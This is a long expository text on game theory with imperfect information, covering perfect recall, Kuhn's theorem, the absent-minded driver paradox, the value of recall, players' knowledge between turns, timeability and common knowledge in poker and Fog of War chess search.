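A statement with n nested uses of "knows" depends only on lists of at most n + 2 players. A program can therefore check any statement in this logic that does not mention common knowledge. Whether a program can also check statements that mention common knowledge is an open question.

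In this model, a player may not know something and also not know that they don't know it. Suppose Ann is the player in their example who is about to make p or q true, and Bob is the onlooker. Ann's strategy is to choose p, but nobody has told Bob, so he does not know that p will be true. He considers another state possible, which differs from the actual one only in that he knows her strategy. The second condition allows this, because it requires only that what he already knows about who knows whose strategy still holds in that state. There, he knows that p will be true. So in the actual state he cannot be sure that he doesn't know it, and negative introspection fails.

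The relation is not symmetric, since from the second state Bob does not consider the first possible. It is still transitive, so positive introspection holds. Hintikka's relation was one-way for the same reason.

Negative introspection holds again when all strategies are common knowledge. The information perspective then contains every list and cannot contain more at any other state, so it is the same at every state a player considers possible. The relation is therefore symmetric as well as transitive, which gives negative introspection.

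We could also restore symmetry by making the second condition require that Bob knows exactly the same things about who knows whose strategy in both states. He would then always know whether he knew Ann's strategy. This seems right for players who agree on conventions openly, because people usually notice whether someone has told them a plan. The Hanabi and consensus results would still hold, since we can choose the states in their proofs to meet the stricter condition. Negative introspection therefore fails because of how the model treats players who have not been told a strategy, not because reasoning about strategies requires it to fail.

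## Perfect recall, and players who forget

The players in both running examples remember everything they have seen and done, but the definition of an information set does not require this. Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker looks at his card and checks, but has forgotten the card by the time player 2 bets. His three information sets after a check and a bet then merge into one, which contains all six deals. The same two actions are available throughout it, so it is a valid information set. A uniform strategy must now make the same choice, fold or call, whatever the card.

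### What perfect recall requires

Kuhn's 1953 paper introduced the condition that rules such cases out. A player's *record* at one of their turns is the ordered list of information sets at which they have already moved, with the action they chose at each. The player has *perfect recall* when, in each of their information sets, all histories have the same record. In ordinary Kuhn poker, when player 1 holds the queen and faces a bet, his record is "checked at {QJ, QK}" in both histories. If he has forgotten his card, the merged set contains histories with three different records, one for each card.

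Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, cite a 1999 result by Ritzberger that splits perfect recall into three independent requirements: players never forget what they did, they never forget what they knew, and each player's past, present and future are clearly separate. A player who doesn't notice that they have been at the same information set before violates the third requirement. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, call this *absent-mindedness*, which occurs when an information set contains both a history and an earlier stage of that history. Kuhn's definition of a game excluded it.

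In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, Halpern and Pass (2022) consider perfect recall unreasonable in practice even for bridge, since most people cannot remember all the bidding and play halfway through a deal. A player who forgets could also represent an organisation whose members want the same thing but cannot tell each other everything, an idea Piccione and Rubinstein credit to Isbell (1957). Two bridge partners are equivalent to one player who looks at a hand, plays a card, forgets the hand and then looks at another. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this equivalence to study teams. Programmers also merge information sets to make a large game such as poker small enough to solve.

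### Indistinguishable histories with indistinguishable pasts

There is a simpler test for games in which players always know how many moves have been made, which Carminati and colleagues call *timeable*. Suppose player i has a cell at every history, including those where others move, and notices their own actions as they take them. Write ha for the history h followed by the action a. Perfect recall then amounts to the condition

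if ha ~_i gb, then h ~_i g

Under perfect recall, if a player cannot tell two histories apart, the player cannot tell their earlier stages apart either, all the way back to the root. Li and Wang state the contrapositive, that once a player can tell two histories apart, the player can also tell apart whatever follows them.

To see that this gives matching records, take two histories in one of i's information sets. They have the same length, and applying the condition repeatedly shows that i cannot distinguish their stages after the same number of moves. Player i has therefore passed through the same information sets in both. Player i also acted the same way at each of them, since i would have noticed a difference and could have distinguished the histories from then on. Conversely, if the records always match, we can choose the cells at other players' turns so that the condition holds. We link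 two histories of equal length whenever continuations of both lie in one of i's information sets, and put histories in the same cell whenever a chain of links connects them.

Players can have perfect recall without knowing how many moves have been made. In the earlier game where a coin decides who gets an offer first and a refusal passes the offer to the other player, each player's information set contains a history of one move and a history of two. The player has not acted in either, so the player's records of the two histories are the same. The condition on earlier stages does not help here, because the histories differ in length and their stages cannot be matched one to one.

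### Kuhn's theorem

Perfect recall determines whether the timing of a player's randomisation matters. A player using a *mixed strategy* draws a complete plan at random before the game and follows it throughout, while a player using a *behavioural strategy* randomises separately at each information set when play reaches it. The equilibrium strategies for Kuhn poker given above are behavioural. Player 1's consists of six probabilities, one for each information set, whereas a mixed strategy needs a probability for each of his 64 uniform plans.

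By Kuhn's theorem, a player with perfect recall can use behavioural strategies, which are shorter to describe than mixed ones, without losing anything. For every mixed strategy, there is a behavioural strategy that gives each terminal history the same probability whatever the other players do, and every behavioural strategy has an equivalent mixed strategy in the same sense.

To prove the first half, let m(I) be the probability that the plan the player draws contains every action in the record for the information set I. Let m(I, a) be the probability that it also contains the action a at I. The behavioural strategy takes a at I with probability

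m(I, a) / m(I)

whenever m(I) is greater than zero, and can do anything at I otherwise. This definition relies on perfect recall, because m(I) would not be a single number if histories in I had different records.

Now take a path on which the player takes a_1 at I_1, then a_2 at I_2, then a_3 at I_3. The record for I_2 consists of the action a_1 at I_1, so m(I_2) equals m(I_1, a_1). Likewise, m(I_3) equals m(I_2, a_2). The behavioural strategy takes all three actions with probability

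m(I_1, a_1) × m(I_2, a_2)/m(I_1, a_1) × m(I_3, a_3)/m(I_2, a_2) = m(I_3, a_3)

which is the probability that the plan drawn at the start contains all three. Chance and the other players contribute the same factors in both cases, so every terminal history has the same probability as before.

Suppose player 1 holds the queen, and his mixed strategy has him bet with probability 1/2, check and then fold to a bet with probability 1/3, and check and then call a bet with probability 1/6. Under the matching behavioural strategy, he bets with probability 1/2. If he checks and his opponent bets, he calls with probability (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3.

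The other half of the theorem is easier to prove. Given a behavioural strategy, the player draws an action for every information set in advance, using the strategy's probabilities, and follows the resulting plan. This works even for a player who forgets, as long as they never meet the same information set twice in one play.

### A player who forgets her own choice

Suppose a player chooses L or R, forgets which, and then chooses L or R again. With a mixed strategy, she can produce LL and RR with probability 1/2 each by tossing a coin beforehand and playing L twice after heads and R twice after tails. No behavioural strategy can do this. If she plays L with probability p the first time and q the second, she produces LR with probability p(1 − q) and RL with probability (1 − p)q. Both are zero only if p = q = 0, when she always plays RR, or p = q = 1, when she always plays LL.

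The difference matters against an opponent. Suppose the opponent guesses L or R without seeing anything, and the player wins if her two choices match each other and differ from the guess. With the coin, she wins half the time whatever the opponent guesses. With a behavioural strategy, she wins with probability pq against a guess of R and (1 − p)(1 − q) against a guess of L. Their product is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller probability is at most 1/4. An opponent who knows p and q can therefore keep her chance of winning to at most 1/4.

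This game has no equilibrium in behavioural strategies. If it had one, the opponent's guessing would hold her to winning at most 1/4 of the time. But against any fixed way of guessing she could win at least half the time, by always playing LL if R is the likelier guess and RR otherwise. Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, cite a similar example by Wichardt (2008) and report that it is computationally hard even to decide whether a given game has such an equilibrium.

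The mixed strategy also has a drawback. The player must remember the result of the coin toss to make her second choice, and from the result she can work out what she chose first. Zheng and colleagues therefore consider behavioural strategies more natural for players who forget. The coin is not a problem for a team, because two partners can agree before play to act on the same toss even though neither will see the other's move.

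### The absent-minded driver

The players so far forget something, but they always know whether they have already made a particular choice. The driver in Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example does not. He leaves a bar and has to choose an exit from the highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0, and the second leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The two exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another, so his single information set contains both decision points.

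A plan that always exits is worth 0 and one that always continues is worth 1. No mixture of the two will ever get him home, since each trip then ends at the first exit or at the motel. But if he randomises afresh at each intersection, continuing with probability p, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². His average payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The driver's average payoff is greatest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. He gains by randomising only because he is absent-minded. Without absent-mindedness, a lone decision maker's average payoff is linear in the probabilities at each information set, so some plan without randomising always does at least as well. Piccione and Rubinstein credit this result to Isbell. The driver's payoff includes a squared term because he must continue at both exits to reach the motel, with the same probability each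 time.

Now suppose he has reached an intersection and believes with probability α that it is the first. If it is the first, continuing with probability p from here on is worth 4p − 3p². If it is the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. He expects

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

and the best p is (7α − 3)/(6α), or 0 if that is negative. This equals 2/3 only if α = 1. But it seems unreasonable for him to be certain that he is at the first intersection. Under his plan he always reaches the first and reaches the second two times in three, so over many trips three in five of the intersections he meets are first ones. With α = 3/5, the best p is 1/3. Continuing with probability 2/3 is worth 8/5 by this calculation, and switching to 1/3 raises it to 9/5.

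He has learned nothing on the road, since he knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection, and his preferences are the same. Yet he seems to have a reason to abandon the best plan for a worse one, since continuing with probability 1/3 at both intersections would average only 1. If he revised his belief to fit the new plan, recalculated, and repeated this until the plan stopped changing, he would continue with probability 4/9. That averages 32/27, or about 1.19, which is still less than the best plan's 4/3.

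Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations at the bar and on the road differ but do not conflict. In their view, a driver at one intersection controls only his action there. He also knows that any reasoning that persuades him at this intersection will persuade him at the other. So he should hold his behaviour at the other intersection fixed at the planned 2/3 and ask whether a different action at this one would be better.

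| Action now | If this is the first exit (probability 3/5) | If this is the second exit (probability 2/5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 8/5 |
| Continue | 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2 | 1 | 8/5 |

The two actions are worth the same, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion paper by the same three authors, states more generally that the decision that is best at the planning stage is also best at the action stage. Piccione and Rubinstein had already given the calculation, after discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson, and they prove that every optimal strategy passes this test.

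The figure of 8/5 is higher than the 4/3 he expected in the bar, although he is following the same plan. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out that he would consider an offer of 4/3 to give up the trip fair in the bar, but refuse it as soon as he reached an exit. The figures differ because 4/3 is an average over trips and 8/5 is an average over intersections. One trip in three ends at the first exit, with a payoff of 0, and includes one intersection. The other two reach both intersections and have an average payoff of 2, so the average over intersections counts each of them twice. The larger figure is therefore not a forecast of his payoff per trip, and he goes wrong if he chooses a plan for the whole trip by maximising it.

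### What the reply depends on

The reply works only if the driver believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a rule that divides the probability of each trip equally among the intersections on it. Under this rule, a driver who follows his plan would believe with probability 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 that he is at the first intersection. His expected payoff would be 4/3 from exiting and 5/3 from continuing, so he would want to depart from the plan.

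Piccione and Rubinstein give a reason to distrust this rule. Suppose a coin decides whether a road has one intersection or two that look alike, and the driver always continues. Under the rule, he believes with probability 1/2 that he is on the short road, so he accepts a bet that pays 1.10 there and costs 1 otherwise. If someone offers the bet at every intersection, he gains 1.10 on the short road and loses 2 on the long one, an average loss of 0.45. A driver who used long-run frequencies would assign the short road probability 1/3 and decline. They nevertheless regard both rules as reasonable and do not choose between them.

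The reply also works only if the driver can randomise. If he must either always exit or always continue, the best plan is to always continue. He is then equally likely to be at either intersection, so exiting is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1, and the plan fails the test. "Always exit" fails too, because he would know that he was at the first intersection and could get 4 by continuing once. Piccione and Rubinstein think the example is most paradoxical in this form, and they see no reason to assume that everyone has a random device.

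Passing the test does not make a plan optimal either. Suppose the earlier player, who chooses L or R twice and forgets her first choice, gets a payoff of 1 for LL, 2 for RR and 0 otherwise. If she plans LL, changing either choice alone would reduce her payoff to 0, so LL passes although RR is better. RR passes too, so passing the test does not show which plan is best.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) reply to their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* by asking why a rational driver should treat a change of action as a one-off that has no bearing on what he will do in identical circumstances later. They note that other authors reach the plan of continuing with probability 2/3 from quite different assumptions. Itzhak Gilboa, for instance, replaces the driver with two people who are equally likely to reach the first intersection and who each take the other's behaviour as given. Piccione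 and Rubinstein object that this game also has an equilibrium in which one person exits and the other continues, with an expected payoff of 2, which the driver cannot achieve.

Everyone in the debate can agree on what the driver should decide in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves call sticking to the best initial plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". The disagreement is over what it means for him to reconsider on the road. The game tree and its information sets do not specify whether he is then choosing one action or a new plan.

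### Changing a plan midway

Piccione and Rubinstein's second example involves no absent-mindedness, and we can present it as a bet on a coin. A player sees how a fair coin lands and may stop with a payoff of 2. If she continues, she forgets how it landed and must guess.

| Coin | Stop | Go on and call heads | Go on and call tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| Tails | 2 | −2 | 4 |

She has to make the same call whichever way the coin landed. Her best plan is to stop after heads, and to go on after tails and call tails, which is worth (2 + 4)/2 = 3. But if the coin lands heads, stopping will get her 2, while going on and calling heads would get her 3, so she would like to change her plan. If she changes it after heads and keeps to it after tails, she averages (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5.

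That is more than any uniform strategy can give her. Joseph Halpern identified the reason in 1997, as Halpern and Pass explain. Under the new behaviour, she calls heads at one history in her last information set and tails at the other. She can do this only if, when she calls, she remembers whether she changed her plan. Since she changes it only after heads, this memory tells her how the coin landed, so the information set misdescribes what she knows. Li and Wang add that she is in effect imitating a player with perfect recall.

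The example can be read in two ways, which give different values. If she can remember a change of plan, her last information set should be split in two, and the problem is worth 3.5. If she cannot, she will still call tails at the end and would lose 6 by going on after heads, so she does best to stop there, and the problem is worth 3. Under either reading, she has no profitable change of plan with the information set as drawn.

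Piccione and Rubinstein give an example that makes the first reading plausible. An officer at the front cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can send an order to fire. Similarly, someone may be unable to remember a detailed report but remember the conclusion they drew from it. This supports Halpern's diagnosis, since an order to fire conveys information about the enemy to anyone who knows when the officer would send it. Halpern proposed a richer model that explicitly represents what players know about the strategy they are using.

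The standard model also assumes that a player remembers her original plan. Halpern and Pass change the payoffs after tails so that a correct call earns 3 and a wrong one loses 6, as after heads. Two plans are now worth 2.5 each. She can stop after heads and otherwise call tails, or stop after tails and otherwise call heads. A player who forgets which plan she adopted cannot work it out from the rules, and if she continues and guesses, she loses 1.5 on average. Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent player might stop in both cases, which is worth 2.

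To avoid these problems, Halpern and Pass define an equilibrium in which players commit to a strategy at the start and consider only alternatives that respect the information sets. With perfect recall, this gives the same equilibria as a definition that lets players reconsider as they go, so the choice between the two definitions matters only when players forget.

### What recall is worth

To measure how much a player loses by forgetting, Berker and several co-authors in 2025 defined the *value of recall* as the ratio of the best payoff with recall to the best payoff without it. They give the player recall by splitting each information set according to the player's record and no further. In the coin problem, this raises the best average from 3 to 3.5, so the value is 7/6. The absent-minded driver can average at most 4/3, but he would always get home and receive 4 if he knew which exit he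 was at, so his value is 3. The player who chooses L or R twice gains nothing from remembering, because she knows her plan and can already pick the best pair of choices.

These numbers depend on the payoffs. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) instead study how much information could be worth under any nonnegative payoffs. They consider a single decision maker who is not absent-minded, and any way of splitting the information sets. Their *value of information* is the largest ratio that any such payoffs can produce. If it is small, the extra information cannot help much under any such payoffs.

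A simple example comes from George Akerlof's work on the used-car market. A buyer is offered a car at a fixed price, and the car is equally likely to be good or a lemon. Without an inspection, the buyer has to make the same choice in both cases. Suppose that buying a good car and declining a lemon are each worth 1, and the other outcomes are worth 0. A buyer with an inspection gets 1, which is twice the average of 1/2 that a buyer gets without one. No other payoffs give a larger ratio, so the value of the inspection is 2.

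To find the value in general, we take a strategy of the better-informed player and draw a point for every terminal history it can reach. We join two points with a line if they require different actions at the same original information set, so no single plan of the less-informed player could reach both. Berker and colleagues call the resulting graph a *conflict graph*. In the used-car example, it is two points joined by a line.

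Suppose we put prizes only on these terminal histories. The better-informed player can collect them all. The less-informed player can collect only a group of prizes with no lines between them, because a single plan must reach every one. The weight of a prize is its size times the probability that chance allows the player to reach it. If we scale the prizes so that the heaviest such group weighs 1, the ratio is the total weight of all the prizes. Graph theorists call the largest total possible under this scaling the *fractional chromatic number* of the graph. Berker and colleagues prove that the value of information is the largest fractional chromatic number over all strategies of the better-informed player.

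If the player already has perfect recall and the new information reveals everything, the value of that information is always a whole number. The conflict graph then has a special structure that makes its fractional chromatic number equal to the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another. For example, someone who must name a card drawn from a jack, a queen and a king has three ways to be right, and any two of them conflict, so the value of seeing the card is 3.

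The value of recall need not be a whole number. Suppose there are five equally likely cases arranged in a circle, with a yes-or-no question for each pair of neighbours. The player sees which case has occurred and then forgets it. She then meets the two questions that her case shares with its neighbours, and forgets the first before she meets the second. Neighbouring cases need opposite answers to the question they share, and she wins a prize of 1 only if both her answers are right.

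With recall, she always wins. Without it, she must answer a question the same way every time she meets it, so she cannot win in two neighbouring cases. Any three of the five cases include two neighbours, so she wins at most two times in five. The ratio of her win rates with and without recall is 5/2, and Berker and colleagues prove that no other payoffs give a higher ratio.

Both values are hard to compute. Deciding whether the value of perfect information reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, so it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a program can check quickly. Here, a solution is a strategy for the better-informed player. The problem becomes manageable if every information set is small.

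Even checking the value of recall is hard, because conflict graphs can take any form and computing the fractional chromatic number of an arbitrary graph is hard. Berker and colleagues prove that the decision problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains problems of deciding whether some choice works against every possible response. Most computer scientists believe this class is strictly larger than NP.

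Forgetting also makes good strategies harder to find. Programs can find an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall in polynomial time, but the problem is NP-hard if players forget. Carminati and colleagues convert a timeable game with forgetful players into an equivalent one with perfect recall, which existing methods for poker can solve. The new game may be exponentially larger than the original.

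### Forgetting on purpose

Recall never hurts a lone decision maker, because remembering more gives them finer information. Berker and colleagues note that recall can hurt a player who faces an opponent. Schlegel and Sun therefore ask what players could achieve if they could deliberately forget something and prove it.

One example is a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described. Someone wants to sell a piece of information, and the buyer wants to inspect it before paying. But once the buyer has seen it, he has no reason to pay, so the seller refuses to show it and they make no deal. If the buyer could commit to forgetting the information unless he paid for it, the seller could safely let him inspect it. In the model, inspection splits the buyer's information set, and forgetting merges the pieces again if he doesn't buy. Perfect recall rules out this merger, so a model that assumes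 perfect recall cannot represent this solution.

People cannot forget on demand, but Schlegel and Sun argue that AI agents could. An agent could examine the information inside a secure part of a computer's hardware, which would then delete everything unless the parties had reached a deal. The seller would have to trust the hardware, and Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that researchers have extracted secrets from such systems.

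## What a player knows when it is not their turn

In the envelope game, the standard definition gives A no cell while E chooses her answer, so during that time even the statement that A knows what is in the envelope has no truth value.

Battigalli and Bonanno extend each player's information sets to a partition of all the histories, including those where the player does not move. They assume perfect recall and use the 1944 definition of a game, in which all the histories in an information set have the same length. The extended partition must meet four conditions.

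1. At a player's own turns, the cells are the information sets of the original game.
2. Players remember their choices. If player i has just taken an action at an information set, every history in i's cell comes directly after that action at that set.
3. Players do not forget. If the history g continues the history h, every member of [g]_i continues some member of [h]_i.
4. Players know the stage, so all the histories in a cell have the same length.

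The second condition puts c and d in separate cells for A. For E, the conditions can leave a choice of cells. Battigalli and Bonanno's small example has the same structure as the envelope game, except that A, who has seen both choices, moves again after E answers. We can suppose that A decides whether to double the stakes.

A makes this decision at one of the histories ca, cb, da and db. E remembers her answer, so she can tell ca from cb and da from db. But the conditions allow her either to distinguish ca from da or to confuse them.

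| E's partition | Her cells after she answers | What might produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Finest | {ca}, {cb}, {da}, {db} | A opens the envelope in front of her |
| Coarsest | {ca, da}, {cb, db} | The envelope stays closed |

Two more partitions lie between these, each splitting only one of the pairs. E does not move again, so her uniform strategies are the same under all four partitions.

The choice of partition affects what E knows. A *subgame* consists of a history and everything that can follow it, provided that no information set lies partly inside and partly outside. One subgame begins at ca, with A's last decision, and another begins at da. Under the finest partition, E knows at ca that the subgame there has begun, but under the coarsest she does not, because she cannot rule out da.

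### The finest partition

The finest partition for player i is the one we built from chains of links when discussing perfect recall. A link joins two histories of the same length if both can lead to the same information set of player i.

Any partition that meets the four conditions must put linked histories in the same cell. Suppose h and g have the same length and both can lead to the information set I. By the first condition, i's cell at I is I itself, so by the third, every member of I continues some member of [h]_i. One member of I continues g, and g is its only earlier stage with the same length as h. By the fourth condition, g therefore belongs to [h]_i. A player who could tell h from g would have to forget the difference before reaching I.

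The chains are necessary because links need not be transitive. One information set may follow both h and g, and another both g and k, while no information set follows both h and k. Battigalli and Bonanno prove that the partition with chains meets all four conditions, so it is the finest partition that does.

If every player has their finest partition, reaching a subgame is always common knowledge. No information set contains histories from both inside and outside the subgame, so no player's links lead out of it. Conversely, if from some history onwards it is always common knowledge that play has passed through that history, a subgame starts there. With coarser partitions, players may not know that a subgame has begun, as E's case shows.

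In some games the choice of partition makes no difference to common knowledge. Battigalli and Bonanno call a game simultaneous when every play passes through every information set, as in the original envelope game. In such a game, all histories of the current length are in one information set of the player about to move, so a fact about the earlier moves is common knowledge only if it holds at all of those histories.

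Bonanno had already defined a minimum and a maximum amount of information at other players' turns in *Players' information in extensive games* (1992), but neither fits Kuhn poker as people play it. With maximum information (the finest partition), player 1 learns his opponent's card as soon as he bets, because he has no later information set to link the two deals he could not tell apart. With minimum information (the coarsest partition), player 2 does not look at her card until player 1 has moved. In the real game, she looks at it when she receives it, and player 1 does not see it before the showdown. All three versions have the same information sets, so the classical game tree does not show the difference.

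### What game-playing programs need

For a long time this gap mattered mainly to people who wanted to reason about knowledge. It became a practical problem when programs began to recompute their strategies during play, a technique called *subgame solving*. A chess program can start from the current position and ignore everything that might have happened instead. A poker program cannot, because its best action with one hand depends on what it would do with other hands and on which hands the opponent cannot tell apart. It has to start from a set of histories that includes, for each history in the set, every history that any player cannot distinguish from it. But when it is the program's turn, the classical game does not specify which histories the opponent cannot tell apart.

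*Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Kovařík and Lisý, 2019) uses *augmented information sets* to describe what a player knows when it is not their turn. Two histories belong to the same augmented information set when the player has the same record at both. This is the record used to define perfect recall, except that it also includes the current information set if it is the player's turn.

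The histories are then divided into *public states*, which must form a tree. If two histories are in the same augmented information set of either player, they must also be in the same public state. A subgame can start from any public state. The finest such division consists of the common-knowledge cells, but the definition also allows a single public state that contains every history.

Augmented information sets model a player as learning nothing between turns. Kovarik and Lisy (2019), in *Problems with the EFG formalism*, compare this to a player who enters the room only when their turn comes, hears from a referee what has happened, acts and leaves. They follow one hand of Texas hold'em, a game in which players hold private cards and bet in rounds as the dealer turns shared cards face up. Both players make only the standard bets. We would expect 12 public states, one for each publicly visible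 step, but the augmented information sets give only five, and these do not correspond to the betting rounds.

A player's record stays the same from one action until their next turn, so histories before and after the dealer turns over a card can share a cell, even though everyone at the table has seen the card. The two players' cells also cover different stretches of the hand, and overlapping cells merge several steps into one public state.

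Kovarik and Lisy use a small betting game to show that no better rule for reconstructing the cells can solve the problem in general. A referee draws a card, A or B, and reveals it. Player 1 has one second to bet a dollar or give up, and then player 2 has one second to do the same. Player 1 wins all the bets if the card is A, and player 2 wins them if it is B.

Player 2 knows the card for both seconds if his eyes are open, but for only one second if he must keep them closed until his turn. The tree, payoffs and information sets are the same in both cases, so a rule that derives players' knowledge from the classical game alone must give the same answer for both and be wrong in at least one. For a program, the difference is whether it can use the card in its calculations while its opponent is thinking.

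Kovarik and Lisy show that unless players are required to know the stage, there may be no finest partition, so we cannot always model players as learning everything as early as possible. For example, suppose a coin lands, two dummy moves follow, and then a player who has not seen the coin must act. She could hear a single beep straight after heads but one move later after tails, or the other way round. If she has no sense of time, neither arrangement lets her tell heads from tails on her turn, because she has heard one beep in any case. Under a partition that refined both, she would be able to tell heads from tails right after the toss but would forget the difference by her turn.

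### Recording what each player observes

The alternative, proposed by both economists and computer scientists, is to make observations part of the game. Battigalli and Generoso (2022), in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, argue that a description of the rules should not depend on who is playing. An information partition violates this principle, since two histories may share a cell either because the player never received the information that distinguishes them or because she forgot it. Battigalli and Generoso therefore describe the messages each player receives during play separately from her memory. A player who receives a message but has no choice to make is "alert but inactive".

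In one example, Ann chairs a committee. She can end the matter, pass it to Dave, or ask Bob and Chloe to vote on two proposals, U and D. If both vote for U, the game ends. If both vote for D, Dave has to approve it, and he receives the same message as if Ann had passed the matter directly to him. If they disagree, Dave receives a message that he must break the tie.

The committee's rules keep Dave from knowing, when he gets the first message, whether a vote has taken place. This works only if he receives nothing when Ann calls the vote. Even the message "Ann has just moved" would reveal the vote, because he would then receive two messages after a vote and one otherwise. Ann receives a copy of each message to Dave, so she is alert at his turns, which the classical information sets do not record.

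*Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid et al., 2019) introduces *factored-observation stochastic games*, in which the world moves from one state to the next as the players act. At each step, every player receives a private observation, which may be empty, and all players receive the same public observation. "Factored" refers to this division into private and public parts.

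A player's *information state* is the sequence of their own actions and observations so far. Histories that give a player the same information state form one of that player's cells, so every player has cells throughout the game, even when it is another player's turn. The public state is the sequence of public observations alone. Every player can work it out from their own information state, so all histories in a cell have the same public state.

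*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) illustrates this with Kuhn poker. If player 1 holds the queen, player 2 holds the jack and player 1 has bet, the full state is (bet, Q, J). Player 1 does not see J, player 2 does not see Q, and an onlooker sees only the bet. Before the showdown, each betting sequence is a public state that contains all six possible deals.

Kovařík and colleagues prove two theorems that connect factored-observation games to game trees. The first concerns trees in which every player has cells at all histories and the histories are also partitioned into public states. Every factored-observation game can be unrolled into such a tree with perfect recall, in which no public state contains both a history and a continuation of it. Conversely, every tree with these properties comes from a factored-observation game.

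The second theorem concerns the game that remains after deleting the public states and the cells of players who are not about to move. This is a classical game with perfect recall in which all the histories in an information set have the same length. Every such game can arise this way, and these are exactly the games that Battigalli and Bonanno consider. But different factored-observation games can leave the same classical game. In the betting game, the card is a public observation if player 2's eyes are open, and he observes it only at his turn if they are closed. Both versions leave the same classical game once the extra cells are deleted.

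### Games that no clock fits

The requirement of equal lengths is sometimes, but not always, a technicality. In the committee, Dave may receive his first message after one move or two. If he has a watch and the message comes sooner when Ann goes to him directly, he can tell that there was no vote. The company can prevent this by delaying the message until a vote would have finished.

*Timeability of Extensive-Form Games* (Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer, 2015) examines when such a timetable exists. A timing gives every history a time at least one unit later than that of the history before it. The timing is *exact* if all histories in the same information set have the same time, and a game with an exact timing is *timeable*. Kovařík and colleagues show that adding dummy moves can make any timeable game meet the requirement of equal lengths, with at most quadratic growth in the size of the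 tree.

Some games have no exact timing. Jakobsen and colleagues describe one in which a coin decides which of two players goes first. Each player in turn guesses whether she was first, and gets 1 if she is right. If the players know only what their information sets allow, neither can do better than an even chance. But if the first player guesses at noon and the second at five past, and both know the timetable, both will guess correctly. An exact timing would have to put each player's turn before the other's, which is impossible. Dummy moves could not repair the game with the offers in the opening section for the same reason.

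We can test whether a game is timeable by shrinking each information set to a single point and drawing an arrow from one point to another whenever a move leads from the first set to the second. The game is timeable exactly when no path of arrows returns to its starting point. If there is an exact timing, every arrow leads to a later time, so no path can return. If no path returns, we can number the points so that every arrow leads to a higher number, and use the numbers as times. A computer can run this test in time proportional to the size of the game.

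Random times do not give an exact solution either, because each player's average time would have to be earlier than the other's, but they can come close. Suppose we draw a whole number i from 1 to N − 1, then ask the first player at time i and the second at time i + 1. A player asked at time 1 knows that she is first, and a player asked at time N knows that she is second. A player asked at any other time is equally likely to be first or second. The probability that neither player learns anything about the order is (N − 3)/(N − 1), which is 98 per cent when N is 101.

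Jakobsen and colleagues prove that every game has random timings that reveal as little as we like. But for some games, the time required grows like a tower of powers, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on, whose height increases with the number of players. They conclude that games without an exact timing do not model any real situation in which the players have a sense of time.

Kovařík and colleagues agree, but they distinguish a milder case, in which one player may take any finite number of actions between two of the opponent's turns. For example, a player may eat another biscuit each time he rolls a six. No timetable with a minimum time per move can fit every possible number of actions. If moves could take arbitrarily little time, a timetable would exist for this case, but still not for the coin game.

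### Public information and common knowledge

Information is public when every player receives it and it is obvious that they all have, as when someone speaks aloud to a group or turns a card face up. Public information is therefore common knowledge, but players can also have common knowledge of something nobody has announced.

Schmid gives an example in which two players each receive a card and the only possible deals are AA, KA, KK and QQ, with the first player's card written first. When the deal is QQ, each player can tell from their own card, so the deal is common knowledge and QQ forms a cell of its own. The other three deals form a second common-knowledge cell, because the second player cannot tell AA from KA, and the first player cannot tell KA from KK. The dealer has announced nothing that separates the two cells, so the public state contains all four deals.

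A program that works with public states has to consider all four deals even when both players have queens. This takes extra computation but causes no error, because a public state is always a union of common-knowledge cells and so contains every deal its players consider possible. The program also never has to work out what one player thinks another might think. It only needs a list of public observations, which the rules of the game usually supply. Kovařík and colleagues therefore recommend dividing games by public information, even though common knowledge would give smaller pieces. In most forms of poker the two divisions are the same.

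In some games, neither common-knowledge cells nor public states are small. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) studies Fog of War chess, in which each player sees only part of the board. A common-knowledge cell in this game can contain 10¹⁸ histories, whereas one in two-player Texas hold'em contains at most about 1.6 million, one for each way of dealing two cards to each player. The paper gives two quite different positions, each after two moves by both sides, that lie in the same cell but are at least nine levels of "I think that you think" apart. Public states do not help because they are at least as large as the common-knowledge cells.

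Zhang and Sandholm's program, *Obscuro*, therefore ignores distant positions, an approach they first proposed in *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (2021). They link two positions at the same depth of the tree when some information set contains continuations of both. This is Battigalli and Bonanno's link with all the players' information sets pooled. As in the ring of deals, the more links it takes to connect a position to the true one, the more levels of "everyone knows" rule it out. *Obscuro* discards a position if it knows that the opponent knows that *Obscuro* knows the position is not the true one.

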